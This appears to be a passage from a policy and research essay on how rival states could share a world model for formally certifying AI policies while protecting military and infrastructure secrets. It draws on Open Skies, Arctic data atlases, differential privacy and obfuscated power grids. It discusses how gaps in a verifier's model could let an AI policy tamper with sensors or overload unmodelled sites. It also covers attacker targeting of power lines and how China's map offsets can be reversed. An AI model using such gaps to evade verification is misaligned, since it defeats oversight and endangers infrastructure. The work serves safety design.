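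### How a breach would come to light

"The base never draws more than 26 MW" is what computer scientists call a safety property, a claim that something bad never happens. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) notes that a monitor can detect violations of such properties because the bad thing happens at a definite moment. A meter at the base's connection could compare the draw with 26 MW and send out only an alarm, so the rival would never see a reading. Both sides would have to examine the meter.

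Some promises have no moment when a breach becomes provable. If the base promises to reduce its load "eventually" when asked, it is never provably late, so the contract needs a deadline. Engineers have also extended contracts to cover probabilities, as in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017). One failure rarely proves that a promised probability was false, and the rival might need years of records to prove it.

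The meter also has to record whether the grid met the terms of the contract. If the voltage was abnormal when the base exceeded 26 MW, the base did not violate the contract, and the fault may lie with the policy.

An alarm may come too late. If the equipment adds 4 MW and the base's draw rises to 27 MW, the grid is overloaded at once. A circuit breaker set to 26 MW would prevent this by cutting off the base, which few armed forces would accept. An alarm during a crisis would also reveal to the rival that the base was mobilising. The owner therefore has to set the bound for the base's busiest day. If the base draws 30 MW on full alert, the bound has to be 30 MW, and no added equipment would pass the check without a live signal or extra supply.

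After an alarm, the certificates that depend on the broken promise can't be relied on until someone corrects the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes something similar for a delivery robot, whose verifier would mark a route as uncertified when the model of that route is unreliable.

### Why random noise conflicts with safety

Statisticians often protect data with random noise, and differential privacy measures how much protection the noise gives. A method $\mathcal{A}$ for publishing $L$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two values $L$ and $L'$ that differ by at most $\alpha$ and any set $O$ of possible results,

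$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(L) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\mathcal{A}(L') \in O].$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the published figure barely helps anyone distinguish the two values. The usual method adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which has density $\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|z|/b}$ with scale $b = \alpha/\varepsilon$. With a scale of 3 MW, any published figure is at most $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely for a site that draws 25 MW as for one that draws 28 MW. For sites that draw 25 and 10 MW, the ratio can reach $e^5 \approx 148$. This much noise obscures a site's exact draw but not whether the site is large or small.

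The noise is centred on the truth, so half the time the published figure is too low to serve as a bound. If the noise is $-4$, the owner publishes 21 MW, an addition of 9 MW passes, and the real load reaches 104 MW. The owner could add padding $t$ to make this rarer. To keep the risk at 1 per cent, it needs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-t/3} = 0.01, \quad \text{so} \quad t = 3 \ln 50 \approx 11.7 \text{ MW}.$$

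The published bound then averages 36.7 MW, although the rival already knew that $L$ was at most 30. An addition of even 1 MW would pass less than 4 per cent of the time, and in about a quarter of those cases the bound would be below the true draw.

No other kind of noise can avoid this. Suppose a method gives the same privacy and keeps the risk of a bound that is too low at 1 per cent for every possible $L$. If $L$ were 30, it could publish a bound below 30 at most 1 per cent of the time. When $L$ is 25, the privacy condition then lets it publish a bound below 30 at most $e^{5/3}$ times as often, or about 5 per cent of the time. If the bound must never be too low, that chance falls to zero, and the owner can only publish bounds of 30 or more. A sound bound has to rule out some values of $L$ completely, which differential privacy does not allow.

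Publishing a figure repeatedly also weakens the protection. If the owner released it with fresh noise every month, a rival could average the releases, and after 100 months the average would typically be off by about 0.4 MW.

### Releasing an obfuscated power grid

Researchers have used differential privacy to publish realistic power grids for other researchers to study. Fioretto, Mak and Van Hentenryck (2019), in *Differential Privacy for Power Grid Obfuscation*, hid the electrical properties of power lines. Their method has three steps:

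1. It adds Laplace noise to each line's conductance, which measures how easily current flows.
2. It computes noisy averages for each voltage level, so that a line's final values stay plausible for its type.
3. It searches for the values closest to the noisy ones that give a working grid with nearly the same generating cost as the real one.

The last step is essential. When only noise was added, at a moderate setting, 0 to 80 per cent of the altered grids could operate, depending on the test grid. At stronger settings, none could. The full method produced working grids in all but one case, each in under a minute.

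Fioretto and colleagues then simulated an attacker who disables the lines that carry the most power. When the attacker used the real data to choose 5 per cent of the lines in one test grid, or 10 per cent in a larger one, operators could restore almost none of the load. An attacker who used the altered data did much less damage and, when enough noise had been added, little more than one who chose lines at random.

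This protection weakened as the altered grid became more realistic. When Fioretto and colleagues required it to match the real grid's costs at seven or more levels of demand, the attacker chose as many as 90 per cent of the same lines as with the real data. A world model for certification would face the same problem because it has to be accurate under many conditions. The simulated attacker was also fairly simple. An attacker using Chio and colleagues' search for the worst combination of failures might learn more from the altered data.

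In *Privacy-Preserving Obfuscation of Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2019), the same three researchers hid generators by shuffling their locations and adding noise to their capacities. The damage from attacks based on the altered data again approached that of random attacks. They also tested the method on traffic data from Ann Arbor, Michigan, with 8,000 real journeys. At the strongest setting, an attacker who used the altered data to disrupt ten roads caused no extra delay, and larger attacks lengthened journeys by less than 20 per cent.

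Wu and Dvorkin extended this work to how a grid's frequency changes in the seconds after a disturbance. They add noise before the Kron reduction, so that reversing the reduction recovers only noisy values. At their strongest setting, the noise has a scale of 6 for generators with a true inertia of 10 units. They then adjust the model to fit a public record of one disturbance. In ten other simulated disturbances, the adjustment cut the typical frequency error from about 0.012 Hz to 0.004 Hz. The fit was worse for disturbances unlike the one in the record, which matters because certification is largely about unusual events.

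None of these altered grids is a sound coarse model, and their designers don't claim they are. They resemble the real grid, but a policy that is safe in an altered grid may still overload the real one. The errors can also make a policy look better than it is. Fioretto and colleagues found that their altered grids often had lower generating costs than the originals, and so were easier to run.

Before certification, developers could still use an altered grid to train and correct a policy, then submit the finished policy for a proof against the hidden model. They would need fewer attempts to get a pass, so the rival would learn less from the verdicts.

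## How states have blurred data they shared

The altered power grids were meant for other researchers, but states have also released blurred data to their rivals or put it where rivals could read it. These releases are evidence about how well blurring protects a secret, though nobody used them to certify an AI system.

### The 30-centimetre limit in Open Skies

The Treaty on Open Skies lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's entire territory to observe military forces. It came into force in 2002 and grew to 34 members, which had made 1,500 flights by October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020).

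The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) limits how sharp the images may be. Photographs and video may have a ground resolution no better than 30 cm, infrared images 50 cm and radar images 3 m. The treaty defines ground resolution as the smallest distance between two objects at which an image shows them as separate. UNIDIR's *Open Skies* explains that the members later adopted a different measure for cameras, under which 30 cm corresponds to about 60 cm under the treaty's definition.

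The negotiators based the 30 cm limit on camera resolution on what analysts needed to see. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the United States and its allies wanted analysts to be able to tell a tank from a truck, and that 30 cm was enough for that. It was too coarse to reveal a tank's model or equipment. Soviet officers knew that American satellites could already take sharper pictures, but they did not want every member of the treaty to have them. Western officials similarly worried about terrorists getting them.

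The resolution limits were meant to protect radar technology as well as secrets on the ground. For infrared, the Soviet Union argued that 30 cm images would help an attacker plan, and the parties settled on 50 cm. For radar, the Soviet Union first wanted no images at all and then offered 10 m. The final figure of 3 m came mainly from American fears about exporting better radar technology. The US Defense Nuclear Agency then had to develop a radar with coarse enough resolution. UNIDIR considers 3 m too coarse to detect single vehicles reliably, so the radar was of little use for counting tanks at night or through cloud.

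A camera that resolves 30 cm from a height of 3,000 m would resolve 15 cm from 1,500 m, so the treaty requires a minimum height for each sensor. The host may inspect the aircraft, put its own monitors on board and forbid the use of a sensor if the aircraft flies too low. It may also insist on supplying the aircraft. These rules kept observers from collecting sharper data. The owner of a world model already has the sharp data, so it would have to prove that the blurred version came from that data.

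Resolution is also an incomplete measure of what an image reveals. When Russia asked in 2016 to use digital sensors, some critics argued that the sensors would let it gather more precise intelligence, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

The treaty also limited how current the information was. Observers had to give 72 hours' notice before arriving, which the Congressional Research Service (2016) notes was long enough for the host to suspend a sensitive exercise. The host then saw the flight plan about 24 hours before the flight. Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, counts this delay among the main limits on intrusion. The crew could not transmit images during the flight. UNIDIR says at least another day passed before the observers received them, which made the images a poor basis for an immediate attack.

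Hosts could use the warning to hide movable equipment, but the treaty could still build confidence about large forces. The owner of a world model does not have this freedom, because if the owner removed a secret site from the model on the day of a check, the verifier might approve a policy that overloads the grid.

Each member also had to accept flights only up to a yearly quota: 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 12 for Germany. The quota covered all visitors combined, so rivals could not get more flights over a country by pooling theirs. A cap on pass-or-fail verdicts would also need to cover all rivals combined. But the members found it hard to divide the flights, because almost all wanted to fly over Russia and Ukraine.

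### Sharing the images with every member

Any member could request copies of the images from any flight, including flights over countries it had no right to fly over itself. NATO had at first wanted to withhold data from other parties. The Senate Intelligence Committee explains that the case for withholding was no longer persuasive once the negotiators had defined the sensors precisely, because each country could then calculate what a flight might reveal to anyone who received the data. The owner of a world model would want to make the same calculation before agreeing to share anything.

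The value of the images depended on what a country already knew. The committee expected the United States to gain little useful information from them at first, since it had its own satellites. Countries without satellites could learn much more. Even at the permitted resolution, they might see military movements, the layout of factories and equipment stored outdoors. The Defense Department therefore planned to warn American facilities before a flight and teach their staff how to cover sensitive items.

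The United States announced in May 2020 that it would withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty, and it left that November. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo objected that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and had refused one flight in 2019. Pompeo also alleged that Russia appeared to be using images collected under the treaty to help target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. The Arms Control Association also reported that critics disputed the administration's reasons for leaving.

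Pompeo's allegation is unproven, but the resolution limit would not have prevented such use. The negotiators set the limit at 30 cm to hide the details of a tank. A large transformer is several metres long, so an image sharp enough for an analyst to recognise a tank will also show the layout of a substation. An owner who blurs a world model would need to choose the level of blur separately for each kind of secret.

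Russia complained about who received the images. After the American withdrawal, Russia could no longer fly over the United States, while America's allies could still fly over Russia. Russia demanded a legally binding promise that the other members would not pass the images on, as Graef describes in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. Sixteen European states rejected its ultimatum on 30 December 2020, though they remained willing to discuss the matter in the treaty's commission. Russia left on 18 December 2021, and the remaining 32 members pledged to carry on. The Russian Foreign Ministry estimated in its *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021) that the treaty's area would shrink by about 80 per cent without Russia and the United States.

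Russia probably lost little secrecy through American access, because American satellites could already photograph the country in more detail. It more obviously lost reciprocity, since the United States could benefit from the flights without allowing any over its own territory. A state might leave a certification scheme for the same reason, even if the blurring worked as planned.

### Averages of the Arctic Ocean

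The closest precedent for a joint model built partly from military data comes from the Arctic. In June 1995 the United States and Russia set up the Environmental Working Group, whose climatologists began compiling Arctic data in January 1996. The US National Snow and Ice Data Center's page *Environmental Working Group Arctic Atlases (EWG)* describes the separate atlases of the ocean, sea ice and weather that resulted.

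The United States and Russia used more than 1.3 million measurements of temperature and salinity for the winter volume of their Arctic Ocean atlas. According to the *Environmental Working Group Joint U.S.-Russian Atlas of the Arctic Ocean, Version 1*, these came from Russian and Western drifting stations, icebreakers and airborne expeditions. The two countries divided the ocean into a grid and published average values for each decade from the 1950s to the 1980s, but not the individual measurements, which the National Snow and Ice Data Center still lists as unavailable.

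Scientists still used the averages. Researchers at the University of Washington merged them with other sources into a database of the world's oceans. NSIDC recommends this database because it may be more suitable for research than the original atlas. The sea ice atlas drew on military data more directly. NSIDC's *Environmental Working Group Joint U.S.-Russian Arctic Sea Ice Atlas, Version 1* lists among its sources measurements that American submarines made between 1977 and 1993 for a then-classified ice climatology. NOAA (2000), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, reported that when the atlas came out in 2000, the director of the US National Ice Center said it would help with navigation and mission planning as well as climate research.

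Averaging protects individual measurements because many different sets of numbers have the same average, so nobody can recover the originals from the average alone. But if one partner supplied all but one of the measurements in a square, it could find the last by subtraction, much as the CIA did with Soviet power use. It would also learn that the other partner had a vessel or station there. Two states building a joint world model from averages would therefore need several contributions from each side in every square.

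As with the secret site's power draw, a safety limit has to cover the worst case, not the average. For a submarine, the worst case is the deepest keel (a ridge on the underside of the ice) in each square, and its depth comes from a single measurement. If the keel reaches 20 m, the data's owner could publish 25 m to hide the exact figure.

### Submarine records of the ice

The US Navy and the Royal Navy have also released more detailed ice data. Their submarines measured the ice with upward-looking sonar, which times a sound's echo off the ice. Tucker's *Submarine Sonar Ice Draft Profiles* describes how a US Army laboratory interpolated and processed the US Navy's digital records so they could be declassified. The public files contain profiles of the ice along a submarine's route and statistics about features such as keels. Maps of the tracks are also available.

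Scientists have continued to add to the collection. ARCUS's *Updated Submarine Upward Looking Sonar Ice Draft Profile Data and Statistics* announced data from 16 cruises, adding to an earlier 25. The submarines had recorded the new data on paper rolls, which researchers at the University of Washington learned to scan and digitise. In August 2015, NSIDC (2015) added measurements from 1960, 1969 and 1970, which it called an important addition to the slim pre-satellite record of ice thickness. The full collection, NSIDC's *Submarine Upward Looking Sonar Ice Draft Profile Data and Statistics, Version 1*, runs from 1960 to 2005.

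Since the tracks are public, much of the remaining protection probably comes from their age. A route from 1960 is little help in finding a submarine today, but the ice measurements have become more valuable to climate scientists because nobody can repeat them. Few facts in a certification model would become safer to share with age and still be useful. A fifty-year-old figure for a site's power draw is as sensitive as a new one if the site has not changed, and if it has, the figure is harmless to reveal but useless for checking a new policy.

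A navy that wanted to release newer records could round the dates and positions. A submarine travelling at 20 km/h can cover up to 4,800 km in ten days, so a measurement dated only to a ten-day period would reveal little about where the submarine was on a given day. Rounding dates would not help hide a substation, because its location is fixed.

Rounded positions can still support a safety proof if the rounding rule is public. A coordinate rounded to the nearest 10 km is within 5 km of the true one, so the verifier can check every position in that range. Random noise would not limit the error in this way.

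### China's shifted maps

China distorts the positions on its maps instead of making them less precise. Most of the world uses WGS-84, the coordinate system GPS relies on. Official Chinese maps use GCJ-02, which shifts each point by up to several hundred metres. Chinese programmers call it the Mars coordinate system, according to Sinosplice's *A More Complete iOS Solution to the China GPS Offset Problem* (2013). An application that uses GCJ-02 throughout works normally, but a GPS position plotted on a GCJ-02 map appears in the wrong place.

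Programmers first tried to correct the maps using known landmarks. The shift is nearly constant within a city such as Shanghai or Beijing, so they could measure it at one point and correct other points nearby. The same correction failed in other cities because the shift varies across the country. Sinosplice recounts that programmers then started collecting data points in more places.

Public software now does the whole conversion. My Data Toolkit's *dtoolkit.geoaccessor.geoseries.cncrs_offset* documents a ready-made function that converts coordinates in both directions. The online tool *People Rectify Coordinates* also offers a more precise method that works by repeated correction. To see why such a method succeeds, let $x$ be the true position, $d(x)$ the shift at that position and $y$ the position on the map, so that

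$$y = x + d(x).$$

Someone who knows the function $d$ but not $x$ can start with the guess $x_0 = y$ and improve it with

$$x_{k+1} = y - d(x_k).$$

Suppose the first guess is wrong by 500 m, and the shift changes by at most 10 m per kilometre. Each step then cuts the error to a hundredth or less, so it is at most 5 m after one step and 5 cm after two. According to the tool's notes, the method is most useful when the original system's pseudorandom number generator has not also altered the coordinates.

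The rule has therefore not stayed secret. Unlike an average, a smooth shift keeps all the information, so anyone who learns the rule can undo the shift on every map. An owner who moved the sites in a world model by a secret rule would run the same risk, because a rival could start working out the rule by recognising just a few sites in satellite images.

Legal penalties still discourage some people from making accurate maps. Geoawesome's *Why is China messing with our GPS coordinates?* reports that China took legal action against almost 40 foreign individuals and organisations, including Coca-Cola, for illegal surveying and mapping between 2006 and 2011. Foreign handheld devices must also show the shifted position or turn off GPS. Service Objects' *Why GPS Coordinates Look Wrong on Maps of China* quotes the law's definition of surveying, which includes processing data about man-made facilities.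 But these rules can hardly stop a foreign army from using a free program in its own country to convert the coordinates.

Shifted positions can also make a certificate wrong. Suppose a delivery drone has to stay at least 300 m from a hospital, and the map shows the hospital 500 m from its true location. If the drone navigates by GPS, it could fly directly over the hospital and still appear to obey the rule. If both sides know that no shift exceeds 500 m, the verifier can require the drone to stay at least 800 m from the mapped position. This keeps it at least 300 m from the hospital, but it has to avoid a much larger area.

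### Keeping a blurred model current

Open Skies produced separate snapshots, and the Arctic atlases summarised whole decades. A world model that certifies policies for a working power grid needs regular updates, and a rival can compare successive averages to uncover changes that a single average would hide. Suppose the owner publishes a site's average power draw over the last 120 months. One month later, the newest month replaces the oldest and the average rises from 15.0 to 15.1 MW. The rival can infer that the site drew $120 \times 0.1 = 12$ MW more in the new month than in the one it replaced. If the site drew 13 MW ten years ago, it now draws 25 MW.

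The owner could avoid this by publishing a bound loose enough that it rarely has to change, but as with any loose bound, some safe policies would be refused.

A world model also covers more than a photograph or an ocean atlas, and its users can test what would happen if something failed. An aerial image may show where two power lines run, but not whether one could carry the load of both. A model may reveal this even if every number in it is blurred. In the earlier example, two lines share a load of 95 MW, and each has a thermal limit of 60 MW. If the owner publishes only that each limit is between 50 and 70 MW, the rival still knows that losing one line would overload the other, since 95 is more than 70.

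The owner could instead publish only that each line can carry at least 50 MW. A policy that adds 5 MW, split equally between the lines, brings each to exactly 50 MW and passes. The rival can't tell from this bound whether the grid would survive the loss of a line. But if the specification requires the grid to survive such a loss, the owner would need to show that each line can carry 100 MW, and blurring can't make that true.

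## Whether military and infrastructure domains must be left out

When blurring fails, the owner may prefer exclusion, which means leaving a domain out of the shared model. Suppose the owner omits the secret site, which uses 25 MW, from the model of the power grid. The verifier then sees 70 MW of demand and 100 MW of supply, so it would pass a policy that adds up to 30 MW. But adding just 10 MW would raise the real load to $70 + 25 + 10 = 105$ MW and overload the grid.

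Deleting the site from the model in effect sets $L$ to 0, the value that makes every policy look safest. Marking the site as unknown would only make the verifier refuse every addition.

### When an exclusion is sound

Split the state of the world into a part $u$ that the shared model describes and an excluded part $v$. Let $m_u$ and $m_v$ be the sets of distributions that a complete model would give for the next state of each part, and let $\hat m$ be the shared model. If the specification judges the two parts separately, exclusion is sound when, for every $u$ and $v$ and every action $a$ open to the policy,

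$$m_u(u,v,a) \subseteq \hat m(u,a) \quad \text{and} \quad m_v(u,v,a) = m_v(v).$$

The first condition requires that nothing in the excluded part can make the shared part do something the model does not allow. The second requires that the policy cannot change the excluded part. Deleting the site violates the first condition because the real load depends on $L$, and it violates the second because an overload would cut off the site's power.

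The owner could meet both conditions by disconnecting the site and giving it its own generators. The policy could then safely add 30 MW. But complete isolation is hard to achieve, because the generators would need fuel delivered by road, and a policy that manages freight could cut off those deliveries. A diesel generator produces about 4 kWh of electricity per litre, so a site that draws 25 MW would burn about 150,000 litres a day, or five large tanker loads.

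The other way is to bar the policy from affecting the domain. In this example, the policy could not add load anywhere on the grid that supplies the site, and the owner would leave that whole grid out of the model. Physical limits would make such a ban more reliable. Kolly and Segerie describe AI agents confined to one subsystem of their environment. Such confinement helps if the subsystem is separate from the excluded domain.

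The United States and China already have one ban of this sort. In November 2024 they agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control and to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command systems (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). But the ban would not prevent an AI policy that runs a civilian grid from cutting the power to a command centre.

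Many military facilities may be too closely tied to civilian networks to simply delete from the model. The Soviet uranium plant in the Urals, for example, took its power from the regional grid, and a modern data centre may serve businesses as well as armed forces. These examples don't show what share of a modern state's forces depends on civilian power and transport. The model's owner would need to trace each site's supply lines before excluding it, and the results would be secret too.

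### The case for leaving domains out

A state may consider some losses intolerable even if they are unlikely. Suppose that having its missile submarines discovered would be a loss of 100,000 units, on the scale where an obscure military site is worth 100. If a hidden proof or a sealed computer raised the chance of discovery by one percentage point, the secrecy cost would be 1,000 units, more than the 900 units for openly disclosing ten obscure sites.

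Leaving these domains out may also keep dangerous knowledge from the AI. In his 2022 draft, davidad makes the world model the only source of information for the central system that trains policies. If the model contains no missile sites, that system can't learn their locations from it or design a policy around them. It could still produce a policy that damages a site by accident.

Laws on grid data and state secrets are a further reason to leave these domains out, since they may prevent officials from disclosing the data even if the officials want to. But a law against handing over data does not obviously forbid sharing a proof that is computed from the data and keeps it hidden, so the legal case for exclusion is less clear when the alternative is such a proof.

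Rivals may also be able to start work sooner if they set aside the subjects they are least willing to discuss, an approach that a Cold War research institute tried.

### An East-West institute that kept to civilian subjects

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), founded in 1972 and based near Vienna, brought together researchers from both sides of the Cold War to study problems common to industrial societies. According to Raiffa, the institute's first director, President Lyndon Johnson had called in 1966 for joint work on problems "other than military and space matters". *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) considers the early agreement to avoid strategic topics "undoubtedly essential" to the negotiations. The talks still took six years, partly because of disputes over East Germany's status.

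The institute's founders excluded much more than military subjects. The American side wanted a project on population, but the Soviet negotiator, Jermen Gvishiani, said it would cause trouble at home. In 1974 the governing council rejected Raiffa's plan for a summer of modelling related to the Law of the Sea negotiations because it was too political. After the British negotiator threatened to withdraw the Royal Society, the institute also agreed not to build a global model, and instead held conferences to review other people's.

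Some of these exclusions did not last. After three years, the Soviets complained in a review that the research programme contained nothing on population, and the institute added the subject to a new project on food and agriculture. According to McDonald, the council's support for research on international negotiations was almost taken for granted twenty years after the Law of the Sea decision. Rivals could likewise begin a world model with a few harmless domains and add others as trust grows.

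Keeping to civilian subjects did not end suspicion. The institute did no confidential research, and Raiffa never locked his office, but in 1981 a British magazine alleged that the institute's Soviet secretary was involved in espionage over North Sea oil. The secretary denied it but resigned at once. The US government withdrew its support in 1982. National security was among the reasons it had given, although Congress doubted that the facts supported the concern. An American academy maintained US membership with largely private money until White House support returned around 1990.

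IIASA's acid rain model shows how useful a model limited to civilian matters can be. It calculated the cheapest way to achieve a chosen reduction in damage to ecosystems. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) reports that it became the official model on which governments based the 1994 protocol on sulphur emissions. By then the Cold War was over, so this success is weaker evidence about cooperation between active rivals. Negotiators also used the model only for advice and could allow for anything it left out. A certificate, however, would permit an AI system to act, so an omission from the model behind it could lead directly to harm.

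### The case against leaving them out

The worst harm an AI system could do may involve the domains that states most want to exclude from the model. A policy that disabled early-warning radars, or did something that armed forces mistook for an attack, could start a war. If the model leaves out the armed forces, the verifier can't check for either.

davidad's plan depends on a complete model in this respect. He expects verification to rule out tampering with sensors because it checks each policy against the entire world model. If the radars are missing from the model, this protection doesn't extend to them. One reader of davidad's draft summarised a key hope of the plan: whatever harm a dangerous AI tries to conceal, at least one model in the set will reveal it, and the policy will fail. But if every model omits the same domain, none of them will reveal harm there.

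Searching for good policies can make an omission more dangerous. Suppose a planner has to place 20 MW of new load in one of two regions. The first contains the secret site, so it has only 5 MW to spare, but with the site deleted from the model it appears to have 30 MW. The second really has 20 MW to spare. A planner that prefers the larger margin picks the first region and overloads it by 15 MW, whereas choosing at random would avoid the overload half the time. Hidden loads make a region appear to have more spare capacity than it does, so such a planner tends to pick regions where the model is wrong.

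A list of exclusions can also give secrets away. If a model covers 1,000 map squares and leaves 12 blank, a rival knows which squares to photograph. The owner could blank out another 108 ordinary squares, so that only one blank in ten hid a secret, but no policy could then safely operate in any of the 120. Excluding a whole category, such as every military base in the country, avoids marking particular places, but the rest of the model may still reveal them. If the owner deletes the site but reports the region's true electricity generation, a rival can find the missing 25 MW with the CIA's subtraction method.

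Broad exclusions would also remove many of the domains where certification could be most useful. ARIA's programme now begins with cybersecurity, and Ammann hopes to extend it to energy, transport, telecommunications, supply chains and industrial processes. Those uses could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

Some cybersecurity work involves no national secrets. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core with a formal proof of correctness. In an American military research programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Rivals could verify public code like this together, whereas a model of how one country's government networks connect would help an attacker choose targets. Excluding all of cybersecurity would protect such network models but also rule out joint work on public code.

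### The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis

A middle position is to describe where a sensitive domain begins, forbid the policy to intrude, and leave out most of what lies inside. The best argument for it comes from what davidad calls the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. ("Deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions.) It holds that people can find a set of understandable features $f_1, \dots, f_k$, each of which gives a course of events $\tau$ a score of 0 or less, such that

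$$f_1(\tau), \dots, f_k(\tau) \text{ all near } 0 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \text{a high probability of existential safety}.$$

A score of 0 means no violation, and existential safety means that humanity survives with its future intact. The hypothesis also requires that an AI system could feasibly keep all the scores at 0. It doesn't require anyone to formalise everything people value. Kolly and Segerie report davidad's comparison with hearing, in which someone who knows nothing about music can still protect people's ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

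Most of the features would measure violations of the boundaries around people and groups. davidad proposes to define these as Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables $B$ that separates an interior $I$ from its exterior $E$, so that

$$P(I, E \mid B) = P(I \mid B)\,P(E \mid B).$$

Given the state of the boundary, information about the interior does not further help predict the exterior. In davidad's example, the AI system would have to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, which cross a person's boundary, but probably not deaths from cancer, which develops inside it.

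Kolly and Segerie apply similar reasoning to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The world model doesn't need a unified theory of physics to keep an AI system from causing an accident there. Verification rejects any policy that risks interfering with CERN's experiments. The same approach could protect a missile base. The model would contain the base's boundary and a rule against interfering with the base, and the owner could keep the missiles and their readiness secret.

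This works less well for the secret site's power draw. A Markov blanket has to include every channel through which the inside and outside affect each other. The power line is one such channel, so $L$ is part of the boundary. The owner can omit the site's radars and workshops, but it still has to give the verifier a bound on $L$ or a hidden proof about it.

A cascading outage is a harder test, because a policy can contribute to one without visibly crossing any boundary. Suppose two power lines supply the region with 95 MW, and either could carry up to 97 MW alone. A policy adds 5 MW of demand at a factory far from the site. Each line now carries 50 MW, and every meter reads normal. A month later, a storm brings down one line. The other would have to carry 100 MW, so its protection equipment disconnects it, and the hospital and the military site both lose power. Without the policy, the second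 line would have carried 95 MW and both would have kept power.

The hypothesis can cover this case in principle, because its features score a whole course of events instead of a single action. For an initial period, davidad would score only the difference the AI system's own actions make. To calculate that difference, the verifier has to simulate the storm with and without the policy, which requires the 97 MW limit. The hypothesis therefore reduces the detail needed about the inside of a military base much more than the detail needed about the networks that supply it.

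The rule also needs a threshold. Switching on any load slightly lowers the frequency of the whole grid, so a ban on all outside influence would forbid every policy. The parties might instead require that each building's voltage stay within 5 per cent of normal. They would also have to distinguish wanted crossings, such as a food delivery, from unwanted ones.

Critics doubt that such rules can be enough. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, a reply to davidad's proposal, argues that no finite set of rules would ensure existential safety. A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's explanation found it quite implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory this way. davidad was optimistic about finding rules that would hold for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution, but Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could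 be risky. davidad also wanted the specification to guarantee some good outcomes, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living. Checking that would require a model of much of the economy.

#### A rule set at the border

A protocol that European governments signed in 1985 required each party to reduce its sulphur emissions, "or their transboundary fluxes", by at least 30 per cent by 1993. A country could therefore comply by reducing the pollution it sent abroad, even if its total emissions did not fall.

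*Monitoring and Verification in the European Air Pollution Regime* (di Primio, 1996) describes how a joint monitoring programme used a model to calculate how much of the sulphur falling on one country came from another. The model used weather data and the emissions that each government reported for its own country. The programme's measurements of air and rain agreed reasonably well with the model's annual averages, but di Primio concludes that the data were not sufficient to verify compliance.

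A rule about borders still required information about what happened inside them. That information was much less detailed than a full account of each country's industry, which partly supports the hypothesis. But approximate averages were useful because pollution accumulates gradually, and they may be too coarse for a power grid, where a blackout can depend on whether one line carries 97 or 98 MW.

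### What rivals could safely work on together

Bucknall and colleagues examine which kinds of AI safety research geopolitical rivals could share. They consider the risks that joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues find research on verification mechanisms and the writing of common protocols less challenging than the other areas. Verification mechanisms mostly confirm claims that someone has already made, so they need not reveal much new information. Common protocols, such as standards for reporting AI incidents, can set down what all the parties already know. Shared infrastructure is riskier because the same computers and software can be used for harm, and evaluations may require sensitive knowledge,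 for example about cyberattacks. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out cooperation on infrastructure or evaluations, and they suggest that rivals could avoid the most sensitive topics within an area and work on the rest.

One of their examples resembles the problem of sharing a world model. Estimating how much damage an AI system's cyberattacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A joint study could mean disclosing it to a rival, which they expect many governments to refuse. Applied to certification, their analysis supports building the verifier together more strongly than filling in the model together. It compares the risks of cooperation without weighing them against the benefits, so it can't show that excluding a domain is worth the loss of safety.

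Even the most sensitive domains can contain something worth sharing. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Sharing them lowered the risk of accidental war, which benefited both sides, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. A rule against sharing anything nuclear would have prevented that exchange.

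### A test for each domain

The owner can divide each domain into smaller parts and put the same questions to each part, in this order:

1. **Is it separate from everything the policy can affect, and from everything else in the model?** If so, exclude it. This costs no safety, provided that the gap doesn't point to the secret.
2. **Would the rival learn little of value from it?** If so, disclose it.
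3. **Would useful policies still pass with a loose bound?** If so, publish the bound.
4. **Is there a proof system or a sealed computer that can handle the exact details securely?** If so, keep them hidden and prove the result.
5. **If every answer is no, can the owner keep the policy away from it?** If so, impose a ban and exclude everything the ban covers. Otherwise, the policy should not receive a certificate.

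The answers depend on the country and the policy, but they might look like this:

| Part of the model | Likely choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, rivers and main roads | Disclosure | The rival can observe them already |
| Fuel and food reserves | Bounds | A guaranteed minimum is enough for many policies |
| Power draw of a military site | Bound | The verifier needs only the maximum |
| Equipment inside the site | Exclusion, with promises about its connections | The policy affects it only through those connections |
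| Limits of critical power lines | Hidden proof | A loose bound can't show that the grid would survive a failure |
| Links between a country's major networks | Hidden check in a sealed computer, once one is secure enough | The model is too large for current zero-knowledge proofs |
| Nuclear command systems | Exclusion and a ban | They need independent supplies, and AI should have no access |

Whether to include the reactions of armed forces is a harder question. A policy can affect them from a distance, so leaving them out is unsound. But disclosing how commanders would respond to a suspected attack would help an enemy plan a real one. Commanders also may not know in advance what they would do, and a hidden proof would be only as reliable as the model of their behaviour.

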